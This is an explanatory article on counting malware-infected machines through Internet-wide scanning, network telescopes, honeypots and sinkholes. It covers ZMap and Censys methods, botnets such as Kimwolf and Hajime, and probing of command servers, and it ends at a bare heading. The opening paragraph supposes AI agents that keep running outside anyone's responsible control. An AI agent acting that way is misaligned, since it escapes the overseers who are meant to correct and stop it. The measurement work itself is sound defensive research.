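# Internet-wide scanning and network telescopes for measuring infected host populations

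## What an infected population is and the ways to observe it

Internet-wide scanning and network telescopes are two techniques for estimating how many machines on the Internet run malicious software. A scan sends a short message to every public address and records which machines answer, and how. A telescope records whatever traffic arrives at a block of unused addresses. Security researchers have long used these methods to follow worms and botnets. The methods might now also be used to count AI agents (language models joined to software that lets them act over many steps) that keep running outside anyone's responsible control.

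An infected host is a machine that runs malicious software under the control of someone other than its owner. Nobody can inspect every machine in the world, so estimates of an infected population are nearly always inferred from packets, the small units in which data cross the Internet. The accuracy of these estimates depends a good deal on how Internet addresses are assigned.

### Addresses, ports and connections

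An Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4) address is a 32-bit number, written as four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 192.0.2.17. There are 4,294,967,296 of them. Network operators deal in blocks of addresses and write a block's size as a slash followed by the number of leading bits its addresses share, so a smaller number means a bigger block. *Understanding IP Addressing and CIDR Charts*, a guide from RIPE NCC, the registry that serves Europe and the Middle East, explains that a /24 fixes 24 bits and leaves eight free, so it holds 256 addresses. A /16 holds 65,536, and a /8 holds 16,777,216, which is one in every 256 IPv4 addresses. The newer version 6 has 128-bit addresses, and there are far too many of them to try one after another.

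Each packet also carries a port number, which tells the receiving machine which of its programs the packet is for. Web servers usually listen on port 80 or 443. Most services use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), and a TCP connection opens with three packets. IETF's *RFC 9293*, the current TCP standard, describes them: the caller sends a SYN, the other side returns a SYN-ACK, and the caller confirms with an ACK. The two sides normally exchange data only after that. If no program is listening on the port, the machine returns a reset instead. If there is no machine at the address, or a firewall discards the packet, the caller usually gets no reply. A probe (a packet sent to find out whether anything at an address answers) therefore commonly brings back an acceptance, a refusal or silence, and silence could have several causes.

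An IP address doesn't always correspond to one machine, partly because machines share addresses. A home router typically has a single public address and gives private ones to the phones, televisions and laptops behind it. When one of these devices opens a connection, the router rewrites the packet so that it appears to come from the public address, records which device it belongs to, and passes the replies back. This is called network address translation (NAT). According to *IP addresses through 2025* (2026), an annual review from APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, NAT puts about 30 billion devices behind some 3 billion addresses that networks advertise to the rest of the Internet. A connection that starts from outside matches none of the router's records, so a probe stops at the router unless someone has set up a rule to let it through.

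The other reason is address churn. Many providers periodically replace a customer's address with another. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Telefónica in Spain, which reportedly reassigns about 90% of its addresses every 24 hours. An infected laptop whose address changes daily appears under seven addresses in a week, and each address it gives up may pass to a customer with no infected machines. Churn therefore makes a count of addresses too high as a count of machines, while sharing makes it too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

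### How malicious software spreads and takes orders

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without human help. The standard example is Code-Red, which appeared in July 2001 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, 2003), a lecture from the San Diego measurement group CAIDA, describes how it operated. From the 1st to the 19th of each month, every infected server tried to connect to randomly chosen addresses, a hundred at a time, to infect the machines it found there. On the 20th, the servers stopped spreading the worm and began flooding an address of the White House website with traffic. This schedule was written into the worm's code, so nobody had to direct the servers.

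A botnet is a set of infected hosts that receive instructions from a common controller. A worm may have infected the hosts, or their owners may have installed a malicious app. The instructions usually come from a command server, though in peer-to-peer botnets the hosts pass them to one another.

Kimwolf, a botnet of mostly Android TV boxes that came to light in late 2025, has the usual arrangement with some modern additions. *Kimwolf Exposed*, an analysis by XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, describes what the program does once it starts. The program decrypts a domain name stored inside it and looks up the matching address through a public name service, over an encrypted connection. It then connects to that address and checks a digital signature, so that it accepts orders only from the real controller. Most of the orders it then waits for are to relay other people's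 traffic, and some are to flood a target. After unknown parties took down the botnet's domains at least three times, the operators began to publish the server's location in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, where no domain registrar can remove it.

Kimwolf also differs from Code-Red in how it grows. SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks* reports that the security firm Synthient traced most of the infections to services that sell access to the Internet through devices in people's homes. A botnet that grows this way does not need to send packets to random addresses, the behaviour that one of the main observation methods depends on.

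### Four ways to observe an infected host

**Scanning** detects only machines that answer. A scanner, which may be a program such as ZMap or a commercial service such as Censys, sends probes to the whole IPv4 address space and records the replies. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that sends free warnings to network owners and governments, says it sends 214 billion TCP packets a day, plus 96 billion UDP packets, which need no opening exchange. Scanning produces a list of exposed services, which are programs that answer connections from anywhere on the public Internet. Finding infections in that list requires a fingerprint, a feature of the reply that identifies a particular program. An infected television behind a home router will normally not be on the list, however good the fingerprint.

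A **network telescope**, also called a darknet, is a block of routed but unused addresses whose operators record incoming traffic and never answer it. To show up in one, a machine must send packets to addresses without checking that they are in use. A worm that picks its targets at random will hit the block in proportion to its size. A telescope covering a /8 therefore receives about 1/256 of the worm's packets "when no bias or bugs", in Moore's words, distort the choice of targets. Not all of the traffic comes from infected hosts. *Internet Background Radiation Revisited* (Wustrow, Karir and colleagues, 2010) sorts it into scanning, misconfiguration and backscatter. Backscatter consists of replies that victims of flooding attacks send to the forged sender addresses on the attack packets, some of which lie inside the telescope. Because a telescope never replies, a TCP connection gets no further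 than its first SYN, so the operators learn that a host tried to connect but not what it would have done next.

A **honeypot** is a decoy machine that answers connections so that its operators can record the visitor's behaviour. According to TechTarget's *What is a honeypot?*, operators usually configure it to appear to have weaknesses worth attacking. They can observe an infected host only if it connects to the decoy and tries something. On 30 April 2026, during a wave of attacks on cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, Shadowserver's honeypots recorded a spike in cPanel machines that were scanning, running exploits or guessing passwords. From this, Shadowserver (2026) concluded that attackers had probably compromised at least 44,000 addresses. The figure is a minimum because it omits compromised servers that attacked nobody that day or attacked only real machines.

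Defenders set up a **sinkhole** by taking over a name or address that the malware looks for, so that infected hosts connect to the defenders' server instead of the controller's. Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Event and HTTP Event Reports March 2022* (2022) includes connections made by web request, through the domain name system and over old chat protocols. Sinkholes give the cleanest evidence of the four methods, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to contact a botnet's command server. In its description of one sinkhole feed, Shadowserver writes that only infected systems or security researchers should appear there. The weak point is coverage, since a sinkhole misses hosts that use a different command server or are switched off. The count can also fall when nobody has removed any malware. The researcher Jose Nazario described how this happens in a Threatpost article: if the sinkholed name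 gets onto a blocklist, networks that use the list stop their infected machines from reaching the sinkhole.

### Choosing the quantity

Researchers must decide what to count before any of these methods can produce a number. Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues wrote in 2007 that "botnet size" had no clear definition, and that different ways of counting members led to widely different estimates. At least six quantities are called size or mistaken for it.

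*Exposed hosts* are machines that offer a given service to the whole Internet. *Vulnerable hosts* run a version with the flaw that the attacker needs. Either group may contain no infections. During the 2025 attacks on Microsoft SharePoint, Shadowserver counted more than 10,700 exposed SharePoint systems and had confirmed just over 300 victims, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A *Tech Times* article of June 2026, reproduced in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*, gives a smaller example for vulnerable hosts. It describes 19 Ivanti Sentry gateways with a critical flaw, and attackers had already installed a back door in at least two of them.

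*Hosts infected at one moment* are those running the malware at a stated instant. *Hosts active in a day* are those that run it at any time within 24 hours. This group is larger because devices in different time zones, such as those of São Paulo and Delhi, are switched on at different times. *Hosts ever infected* are all the machines the malware has reached since its release, including those since cleaned. The section of the 2007 paper headed *Size Matters, But What Does It Mean?* calls this last quantity the botnet's footprint, which shows how far the infection has spread. It contrasts the footprint with the live population, the bots present in the command channel at the same time, which indicates what the controller could do with the botnet at that moment.

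*Distinct addresses seen* is the odd one out, because it does not count machines. It is also the one that the instruments deliver.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a botnet's malware attacks a brand of TV box through a remote-management port and has infected 10,000 boxes in total by the end of a certain week. A scan that week finds 60,000 boxes of the brand with the port open to the Internet, and 25,000 of these still have the flaw the malware exploits. Owners had cleaned 2,000 of the infected boxes before the week began, and another 2,500 stay unplugged all week. The other 5,500 come on at some point every day, but only 3,500 are running at noon on Wednesday.

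Suppose defenders control the botnet's domain name and record every connection from those 5,500 boxes over seven days. Of these, 3,000 get a new address from their providers each midnight, and no two boxes get the same one, so they produce 21,000 addresses. Another 1,500 keep one address each for the week. The remaining 1,000 are in 100 hotels, with ten boxes in each hotel sharing one public address. The week's log therefore contains 21,000 + 1,500 + 100 = 22,600 addresses.

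| Quantity | When | Invented botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed hosts | during the week | 60,000 |
| Vulnerable hosts, among those exposed | during the week | 25,000 |
| Hosts infected at one moment | Wednesday noon | 3,500 |
| Hosts active in a day | Wednesday | 5,500 |
| Hosts ever infected | up to Sunday night | 10,000 |
| Distinct addresses seen | Monday to Sunday | 22,600 |

The sinkhole log contains more than twice as many addresses as the botnet has ever had machines. Wednesday's page, however, has only 4,600 addresses (3,000 + 1,500 + 100) for 5,500 infected boxes, because the ten boxes in each hotel share one address and a single day is too short for churn to inflate the count. The infected boxes also may not all be among the 60,000 exposed ones. If only one box in each hotel is open to the Internet, and the malware reached the other nine through it, then 900 infected boxes are not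 exposed and no scan will find them.

Real counts show much the same pattern. When Code-Red came back in August 2001, Moore found at most about 180,000 addresses in any two hours but more than 2 million over roughly a week. After XLab took over one of Kimwolf's command domains, it logged about 1.36 million addresses on 3 December 2025, 1.83 million on the 4th and 1.5 million on the 5th. The three days together had 2.7 million distinct addresses, and the total eventually passed 3.66 million. XLab warned that addresses were not the same as devices, and estimated that "more than 1.8 million" machines were infected. That is close to the peak day's number of addresses, so it holds only if the boxes XLab missed (on other command servers, or switched off) outnumber those it counted twice. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but XLab has good reasons for it, particularly that the peak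 came on a day when other parties had knocked out some of the botnet's usual servers and driven more of its boxes to the sinkhole.

Confusing exposure with infection can distort a count more than churn does. In March 2025, reports said that a botnet named Eleven11bot had infected 86,400 devices. GreyNoise (2025), a company that studies scanning traffic, traced the figure to a signature that belonged to the ordinary remote-management protocol of devices with HiSilicon chips, and thought the true number was probably below 5,000. The reported figure had in effect counted devices of a certain type, whether or not they were infected. Shadowserver, which had been tagging devices by the same signature, suspended its count, as its *Compromised IoT Report* records. However, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Nokia Deepfield, which was following the botnet's attacks, estimated that more than 30,000 devices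 were taking part.

The quantity to measure depends on what the number is for. Estimating how large an attack a botnet could launch requires counting the hosts running at one moment, while a provider planning a clean-up needs to count every machine that still carries the malware, including those that are off. The choice also includes the length of the counting window, which ranged from 20 minutes to a month in the published estimates that Böck and colleagues reviewed, with 24 hours the most common. A short window avoids counting the same machine twice because of churn, but it misses the machines in a global botnet that are off at any given time.

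## Scanning the whole Internet with ZMap, Censys and Shodan

A short counting window requires a fast scanner. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, needed about three months and three machines to try port 443 on every public IPv4 address. Many machines change address in that time, so a scan that slow can count them twice. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) described ZMap, a free program that tries one port on every address in about 44 minutes from a single entry-level server on a gigabit connection. ZMap has since become a standard tool. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) traced 35% of Internet-wide TCP scan packets in early 2024 to it, excluding modified copies that no longer carry its identifying mark.

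### Visiting every address once, in random order

ZMap scans addresses in a random order. Numerical order would be simpler, but it would send a burst of packets to each network in turn, and if a distant network failed for a minute, the scan would lose a whole block of neighbouring addresses. A random order spreads out both the load and the losses. It usually requires keeping track of which addresses are done, but ZMap avoids this by using arithmetic to calculate each next address.

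Let p be 4,294,967,311, which is 2^32 + 15 and the smallest prime above 2^32. Every prime has numbers called primitive roots. If g is a primitive root of p, then multiplying any number between 1 and p − 1 by g again and again, and keeping only the remainder after division by p, produces every number from 1 to p − 1 exactly once before the starting number comes up again. (In mathematical terms, these numbers form a cyclic group under multiplication, and g generates it.) ZMap picks a primitive root and a starting number at random, computes

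next = (g × current) mod p

at each step, and reads the result as a 32-bit address.

On a toy Internet with 4-bit addresses, numbered 0 to 15, the scanner could use 17, the smallest prime above 16, and 3, one of its primitive roots. Starting from 5 and multiplying by 3 modulo 17 each time, it generates 5, 15, 11, 16, 14, 8, 7, 4, 12, 2, 6, 1, 3, 9, 10, 13, and then returns to 5. It skips 16, which isn't an address, and never reaches 0. On the real Internet, it skips 15 numbers and never reaches 0.0.0.0, which is reserved anyway.

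The program therefore stores only three integers: the root, the starting address and the current address. There are about a billion possible roots, and using a new one for each scan gives a new order. A researcher can sample a random 1% of the Internet by running 1% of the sequence. Newer versions of ZMap apply the same method to pairs of address and port, using primes as large as 2^48 + 23, so that a scan of many ports also visits its targets in random order. Even when ZMap runs at full speed, a block of 256 addresses receives only about one packet every 10.6 seconds.

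### Recognising replies without keeping records

An ordinary network program records each connection it opens so that it can match the reply and notice when none comes. This is slow with billions of targets, so ZMap keeps no such records. Instead, it calculates a check value from the destination address and a secret number that is new for each scan. It writes this value into the probe's source port and initial sequence number, two fields that a sender can set freely. Under TCP, the target replies to that port and acknowledges that sequence number. When a packet arrives, ZMap repeats the calculation with the sender's address and discards the packet if the values don't match. This removes stray traffic and late replies to earlier scans.

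Probing an address that doesn't respond takes one packet, the SYN. A closed port takes two, the SYN and a reset. An open port takes three, because the target answers with a SYN-ACK and the scanning machine's own operating system, which has no record of the connection, replies with a reset that closes it.

Because ZMap keeps no record of its probes, it also sets no separate deadline for each one. It accepts valid replies until eight seconds after it sends its last packet. In a test on 4.3 million addresses, 99.9% of the replies arrived within 8.16 seconds. Nmap, the older tool, waited only 250 to 300 milliseconds at its fastest setting. With one probe per address, it found about 18% fewer hosts than ZMap, and at its measured speed it would have needed 62 days to scan the Internet.

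Some hosts send the same response tens of thousands of times, so ZMap now keeps a record of its last million responses and drops repeats. Its original SYN probes also lacked the optional fields that operating systems normally include. Durumeric and colleagues report in their ten-year review that adding just one of these fields found 1.5 to 2% more services on port 80, apparently because some hosts or firewalls had been ignoring probes that didn't look like ordinary traffic.

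### How long a scan takes

A gigabit Ethernet link carries at most 1.488 million minimum-size packets a second. ZMap reached about 97% of that, or 1.44 million. Setting aside the reserved blocks, such as those for private networks, leaves about 3.7 billion addresses to probe:

3,700,000,000 ÷ 1,440,000 ≈ 2,570 seconds ≈ 43 minutes

That is for one port. For all 65,535 ports it becomes

65,535 × 2,570 seconds ≈ 168 million seconds ≈ 5.3 years.

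This matters because most programs don't keep to their assigned ports. *LZR* (Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric, 2021) found only 3.0% of web (HTTP) services on port 80, and only 6.4% of services using TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, on port 443. To find 90% of TLS services, a scanner would have to try 40,000 ports, which would take more than three years at the speed above. Services on unexpected ports were also less secure, which *LZR* traced to Internet-connected devices, the machines that make up many botnets. A faster connection shortens the scan, but a scanner that sends more packets also gets blocked more often.

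### From an open port to an identified program

A SYN-ACK shows that something at the address accepted a connection, but not which program did so, or even that there is a program. Firewalls and other devices in the path (middleboxes) sometimes accept connections on behalf of machines that offer no services. Researchers therefore scan in two phases. ZMap lists the addresses that answered, then a second tool connects to each and attempts the opening exchange of a particular protocol, known as an application-layer handshake. The second tool is usually ZGrab, which can, for example, request a web page or negotiate encryption and save the server's certificate.

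On an unusual port, a scanner doesn't know in advance which protocol to try. LZR, built by Izhikevich and colleagues, identifies the protocol from the host's replies. It sends data over the new connection, drops any host that doesn't acknowledge it, since a real service must, and waits for the others to respond. According to APNIC's *Identifying unexpected Internet services* (2021), the server sends data first in 8 of the 30 protocols tested, and in 10 others it sends a recognisable reply even if the client opens with the wrong protocol. A single packet could identify up to 16 of the 30. On uncommon ports, LZR ran nearly 55 times as fast as ZGrab.

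### How Censys keeps a current map

Censys began in 2015 as a university project that ran weekly scans of 11 protocols. It is now a company that sells a continuously updated index of Internet services and gives approved researchers free access. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's staff, describes how the company handles the five-year problem.

The company scans every IPv4 address daily on about 100 of the most responsive ports and another 100 or so assigned to protocols of special interest. It scans cloud providers' networks at least daily on 300 ports. A background scan covers all the ports at about 8 gigabits a second. The paper says this scan covers 100 ports a day and completes a full pass every nine months, but at 100 ports a day a full pass would take nearly 22 months. Nine months is more consistent with the bandwidth, since scanning at eight times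 ZMap's gigabit speed would cut a full pass from 5.3 years to about eight months.

Nine months is still far too slow for services that come and go, so Censys also predicts where to find them. It uses several dozen statistical models, which draw on existing data about a network, its location and its services, to choose combinations of address and port to probe. For example, if many of a provider's routers had a management page on port 8443, Censys might try that port on the provider's other addresses. This finds services that Censys would otherwise have missed, but it also biases the index, because only some service locations are predictable. Durumeric and colleagues suggest that researchers who want a representative sample scan a random subset themselves. For the same reason, a Censys count of infected devices can't be treated as a random sample.

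For each candidate, Censys tries to complete the handshake of a known protocol, using a method modelled on LZR. For example, if a mail server answers a web request with a mail error, Censys records a mail server. It rechecks every listed address-based service at least once a day. Censys scans from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong. When a service fails to answer, Censys tries from its other sites, marks the service for removal, and deletes it after 72 hours. It keeps retrying deleted services for 60 days in case they return.

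### The 2025 evaluation

Nobody has a complete list of Internet services, so the Censys team tested the coverage of its index against a sample. For a week from 20 August 2024, they used ZMap to probe a random 0.1% of all combinations of address and port, then checked whether the services they found were in the index. It contained 98% of those on the ten most popular ports, 97% of those on the top hundred, and 62% of those on all ports.

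To compare Censys with four rivals, researchers picked 10,000 random addresses, looked them up in each engine, and connected to every reported service to see whether it was still online. The three coverage rows in the table show the share of all these live services that each engine had listed.

| | Censys | Shodan | Fofa | ZoomEye | Netlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services the engine reports | 794 million | 810 million | 3.1 billion | 3.5 billion | 877 million |
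| Still online when rechecked | 92% | 68% | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Not duplicates | 100% | 100% | 65% | 99% | 63% |
| Live, distinct services (estimate) | 730 million | 550 million | 403 million | 346 million | 270 million |
| Coverage, ten most popular ports | 96% | 80% | 63% | 82% | 63% |
| Coverage, rest of the top hundred | 92% | 40% | 62% | 54% | 27% |
| Coverage, all other ports | 82% | 10% | 43% | 26% | 3% |

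The engines' reported totals are nearly useless for measuring coverage. Only about 346 million of the 3.5 billion services ZoomEye reports are live, since some of its entries are more than three years old. Censys reports the fewest services but has the most live ones.

Censys designed and ran this test and came out ahead, so the results call for some caution. It rechecked entries with ZGrab, which comes from the same research circle, and other software might have confirmed a few more of the rivals' entries. But the engines ranked the same by accuracy as by how recently they had scanned their entries, which the choice of checking software wouldn't explain. For unusual ports, the 62% from the random sample is a safer guide than the 82% in the table, because the comparison between engines leaves out every service that all five missed.

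### What is known about Shodan

Shodan launched in 2009, six years before Censys, and became known for revealing how many household devices and industrial controllers were open to the Internet. Durumeric and colleagues write that relatively little is known about how it and the other engines operate. Much of the evidence on Shodan therefore comes from a competitor's observations of it from outside.

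In September 2024 the Censys team started 100 honeypots in Google's cloud, at eight-hour intervals, to measure how quickly Censys and Shodan would find them. Shodan took 76.5 hours on average to find a service and Censys took 12.3. Shodan never tried two of the less common ports. The team also checked whether the labels were accurate. Shodan listed 216,000 systems running CODESYS, a program for industrial controllers, but only about 2,600 were real. It had applied the label to anything on port 2455 whose reply contained the words "operating" and "system", which included hundreds of thousands of web servers. Censys listed 2,700 such systems, of which 2,500 were real.

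These tests don't establish how often Shodan visits each port, or how long it keeps a service that has stopped answering. Its 32% share of dead entries suggests that it keeps such entries longer than Censys does. The entries in a Shodan count are best treated as candidates to connect to again, and there will be few of them on ports outside the top hundred.

### Lost probes and blocked scanners

Durumeric and colleagues originally estimated that ZMap missed few hosts. In 2013, they sent between 1 and 25 SYNs to each address in random samples and found that the number of responding hosts stopped growing after about eight. Taking that plateau as the true number, one probe found 97.9% of hosts and two found 98.8%. However, they ran the experiment from one university, so their estimate of missed hosts excluded any that never answered probes from there.

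Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues (2020), in *On the Origin of Scanning*, repeated the measurement from several places at once. On three dates in late 2019, they scanned the whole IPv4 space from Censys and from academic networks in Australia, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States. On one of those dates, they also scanned from a commercial cloud provider. All the scanners used the same random order, so they reached each address at about the same time. The researchers counted a host as real if it completed a handshake with any scanner. With one probe, a single location missed 1.6 to 8.4% of web servers, 1.5 to 4.6% of encrypted web servers, and 8.3 to 18.2% of machines offering SSH, a protocol for remote login. The median coverage for encrypted web servers was 96.3%, lower than the earlier figure of 97.9%.

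Sending two back-to-back probes instead of one reduced the share of web servers typically missed only from 4.5% to 3.1%. If losses were independent, the second probe would have squared the miss rate, reducing it to about 0.2%. But in more than 93% of cases where one of the two probes was lost, the other was too. Temporary faults seem to cause much of this, since short outages that affected only some of the scanning locations coincided with 14 to 36% of the temporary losses. Sending one probe from each of two locations raised median coverage to 98.3%, and adding a third location raised it to 99.1%. The choice of locations made little difference as long as they were reasonably far apart.

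Networks also block scanners on purpose, especially those that run every day. Censys couldn't reach 5% of web servers in any of the three scans. Two thirds of those servers belonged to three hosting companies, but some countries were badly affected. Censys was missing 43% of the web servers in Bangladesh and 27% of those in South Africa. A study that used this data to count infected web servers by country would have greatly undercounted those in Bangladesh. Censys has since changed the addresses it scans from, and using a new address alone increased its coverage of web servers by more than 5.5%.

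Some differences depend on where the scanner is. About 1% of Japanese web servers and 2% of Australian ones answered only scanners within the country. More than 100 American networks, many of them belonging to small health, finance and utility companies, could not be reached by the scanner in Brazil. These numbers are small globally, and Wan and colleagues conclude that they rarely change the results of whole-Internet studies. The differences can still distort a study of one country or industry.

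Scans missed some SSH hosts for reasons specific to SSH. The Chinese cloud company Alibaba detected the scans partway through, and all its SSH hosts then reset every connection from the scanner. The most common SSH server program also refuses new connections at random when too many clients haven't yet logged in. Scanners can easily get around these random refusals by retrying. In two of the networks tested, up to eight retries produced a handshake with 90% of the responding hosts.

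### Machines that no scan reaches, and answers with no machine behind them

All these percentages are shares of the hosts that answer at least one probe, so they exclude laptops, televisions and other devices behind home routers. The APNIC figures given earlier imply roughly ten devices for every advertised address. A scan with 99% coverage can therefore still miss most devices, and sending more probes from more places won't reach them.

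Short-lived cloud servers answer scans, but they may be gone before a scanner reaches them. A customer may rent a server for only a few hours, after which the provider assigns its address to someone else. If a server runs for six hours and a scanner tries its port once every 24 hours, the chance of finding it is one in four. On a port that only the nine-month background scan visits, the chance is about one in a thousand, unless a prediction prompts an earlier scan. Censys may also keep an entry for up to three days after the server has gone. Time of day matters a little even for ordinary services. When ZMap scanned 1% samples around the clock, the number of hosts found varied by 3.1% either way.

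Middleboxes inflate the count. Some answer on every port, and some acknowledge data, so they pass LZR's first filter. In the Censys team's random sample, only 0.2% of hosts gave nearly identical answers on more than 20 ports, but in a scan of all ports, false services from such hosts outnumbered the real ones, because one host can produce 65,535 entries. The team removed these false services before calculating any of the coverage figures above, and anyone who scans all ports has to do the same.

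A scan of addresses also misses many websites because one server can host thousands of sites and returns the right one only to a visitor who asks for it by name. Censys collects names from public logs of encryption certificates and from other sources, and requests those sites separately.

The IPv6 address space is too large to scan exhaustively. A single standard IPv6 subnet, which may serve one household, has 2^64 addresses, and ZMap would need about 400,000 years to probe them all at 1.44 million probes a second. Scans therefore have to start from addresses that are thought to be in use. Censys looks up the addresses of known domain names and has begun to predict others, but its evaluation leaves out IPv6 because this work is at an early stage. Most public servers also have an IPv4 address, so IPv4 scans can still reach them, but scanning can't measure how many infected machines are reachable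 only over IPv6.

### Rate limits, opt-outs and the law

Researchers can't ask billions of address holders for permission before scanning, and there is no equivalent of the robots.txt file that websites use to turn away crawlers. In 2013, the inventors of ZMap therefore proposed that researchers clear a scan with the local network's administrators, check that it won't overload any network, and scan no more than the research requires. They also recommended that the scanning machine's address lead to a web page that explains the scan's purpose and offers a way to opt out, and that researchers spread the traffic over time and over several source addresses where possible. Their own regular surveys took 12 hours instead of 44 minutes and used 64 source addresses.

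ZMap's developers received 145 emails about roughly 200 scans they ran over about a year. Most were polite requests or warnings that their university might have an infected machine, but 15 were hostile, and in two cases somebody retaliated with a flood of traffic. The developers excluded 91 organisations and individuals, who held 0.11% of public addresses. Censys scans far more but now excludes only 39 organisations, which hold 0.03%. Operators may have got used to scanning. It is equally possible that those who object now block the scanner without writing, which would fit what Wan and colleagues found. Either way, opt-outs reduce coverage much less than blocking does.

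The ten-year review by Durumeric and colleagues also recommends that researchers look for existing data before scanning, test new probes on their own equipment, and verify that opt-out requests come from the network's real owner. Opt-outs should expire after a year or two because addresses change hands. Testing matters because even a probe that fully complies with its protocol can do damage. One such probe from Censys triggered a bug in a large number of Juniper routers.

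Researchers are advised to reuse data because scanning generates a lot of traffic. Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues (2024), in *Have you SYN me?*, found that openly declared scanners, such as research groups and security companies, made up 0.16% of the sources scanning the Internet but sent almost a third of the packets. Klick, Lau and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Internet Citizenship*, proposed scanning everything once and then rescanning only the blocks that had contained something of interest. On six months of Censys data, this would have cut traffic by 25 to 90% and missed 1 to 10% of hosts, depending on the protocol and on how much loss the researcher accepts. Skipping blocks risks undercounting infections, since a new outbreak may well appear in blocks that were empty before.

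The scanning literature covers the law only briefly. The 2013 ZMap paper tells researchers not to exploit flaws or enter protected systems, and to follow any special local rules. Censys states that it complies with American law and European data protection rules and that it never bypasses a login. Many cloud providers forbid scanning in their terms, even where the law allows it. In 2012, an anonymous group used default passwords to log in to thousands of devices, turned them into a botnet named Carna, and used it to scan the Internet. The survey succeeded technically, but the ZMap paper notes that it was illegal. A lawful scanner can't log in to a suspicious machine to see what it is running, so it has to detect an infection from what the machine sends to anyone who contacts it.

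## Telling an infected machine from a healthy one by scanning

Few services send replies that explicitly identify them as part of a botnet. A reply is strong evidence of infection only if a healthy machine would have no reason to send it, and establishing that takes some work.

### Traces in ordinary replies

The easiest infections to find are those that add something to the machine that outsiders can see. Shadowserver lists members of the 7777 botnet, for example, which run a remote-login service on port 7777. It also lists servers on which an intruder has installed a key for getting back in. Under SSH, a client can offer a public key, and the server indicates whether it would accept that key before the client has to prove that it holds the private half. A scanner can therefore offer a key that attackers are known to use, note the answer and disconnect without logging in. Owners don't knowingly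 authorise an attacker's key, so acceptance is strong evidence, as long as the server refuses a freshly made key. (A decoy might accept anything.)

Scanning can also identify command servers. Akamai, which runs a large content-delivery network, analyzed a variant of the Mirai malware and found a command server's address in the code. Some of the server's ports returned an unusual login prompt, and a Censys search for that prompt found more of the botnet's infrastructure.

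These fingerprints miss any host that doesn't display them. In January 2025 Censys found 221 hosts infected with Murdoc, a Mirai variant that attacks AVTECH cameras and Huawei routers, while other sources reported more than 1,300. If both figures describe the same population, the scan found about a sixth of it. Operators can also easily change a login prompt in the next version of their software.

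### Asking a peer-to-peer botnet for its members

The hosts in a peer-to-peer botnet need a way to find one another, and researchers can often use the same method to find them. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues did this for Hajime, a botnet that infects routers, cameras and similar devices, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019).

Hajime's bots find each other through BitTorrent's distributed hash table, a public lookup table spread over users' computers that lists who has each file. Each day, a bot computes a hash from the name of a Hajime file and the date, then looks it up in the table to find other bots that can supply the file. The bot also lists its own address there. The researchers had reverse-engineered the malware, so they could compute the same hashes.

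For four months from late January 2018, the researchers looked up the hashes every 16 minutes, since a listing lasts only 32 minutes. They included hashes for the two days before and after the current date because some devices have wrong clocks. A computer with a long list returns only a random part of it, so they kept querying each computer until at least three quarters of its replies had contained nothing new.

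A listing could be out of date, so the researchers also contacted each address and began Hajime's file-transfer handshake, in which the two sides exchange public keys. A host that completes the exchange is almost certainly running Hajime. The key also identifies the bot better than its address does, because the key stays the same when the address changes and differs between two bots that share an address.

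Herwig and colleagues counted about 40,000 bots in a typical 20-minute period until late March. The number peaked at 95,746 in May, 31 hours after the operator added an attack on a type of fibre router. Counting keys over months greatly overstates the number of devices, because a bot generates a new key whenever it is reinfected or updates its core program. The four months yielded 10.5 million keys.

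A reply from the malware itself is better evidence of infection than a banner, but whether a scanner can get one depends on the botnet's design. If infected hosts receive commands from a central server and accept no incoming connections, the scanner can query only the server.

### Probing for command servers

A command server has to answer newly infected devices, so a scanner that imitates one may be able to find it. In *BotScan*, Alam, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this by looking for servers that respond.

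The researchers collected 1,842 recent malware samples, ran each in an isolated environment for at least three hours, and recorded its exchange with its command server. They then sent the same packets to that server from a different address. If the server responded, later probes could reuse the packets without running the malware. This worked for 72% of the samples, 61% with the packets unchanged and 11% after the software filled in details such as the sender's address. It definitely failed for only 3%, mostly because their encryption varies from one run to the next. The remaining 25% either never started or never had a useful exchange with their server.

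The researchers next had to choose which addresses and ports to probe. Past records of 18,200 command-server locations included 6,350 different ports, so trying every combination was infeasible. However, command servers cluster at nearby addresses. Mirai command servers made up 0.75% of addresses in the 256-address blocks where researchers had previously found them, but only 0.06% in blocks 16 times as large.

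BotScan scores blocks of 256 addresses to decide which to scan next. A block gets 100 points for each live command server confirmed there, 10 for each previously reported server that is online but doesn't respond to the probes, and 1 for each that is offline. It also gets part of its neighbours' scores, with less weight for more distant blocks. BotScan scans the block with the highest score, updates the scores and repeats the process.

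The scanner finds the open ports within a block and tries up to 20 per address, starting with those that command servers have used most often. It connects, waits five seconds in case the server sends data first, and then replays the recorded packets. A reply counts as a detection if it matches one in the database, apart from fields such as timestamps that normally vary.

Alam and colleagues tested BotScan's strategy on 2.5 million addresses that contained 11 previously reported servers, four of which were still live. After trying a million combinations of address and port, BotScan had found 33 new live servers, compared with 17 for the best of three simpler strategies. Two longer case studies found 896 live servers, including 112 that three widely used threat feeds had not reported.

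In the paper, "command server" also covers any member of a peer-to-peer botnet that admits new bots. Of the 382 servers in the first case study, 198 belonged to the peer-to-peer botnets Hajime and Mozi, so more than half were ordinary infected hosts.

The team tested BotScan on 528 known command servers and 800 harmless ones. Its sensitivity was 74.8% and its precision (the share of detections that are correct) was 98.8%, or about 395 correct detections and five false ones. A single pass over the Internet would have much lower sensitivity. In the second case study, the researchers probed 38 blocks every two days for 20 days, and the median server responded to one probe in ten. Over about ten rounds, the typical server must therefore have responded just once, and others probably never did. A list of command servers also doesn't show how many machines each one controls.

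### Infections that hide the host

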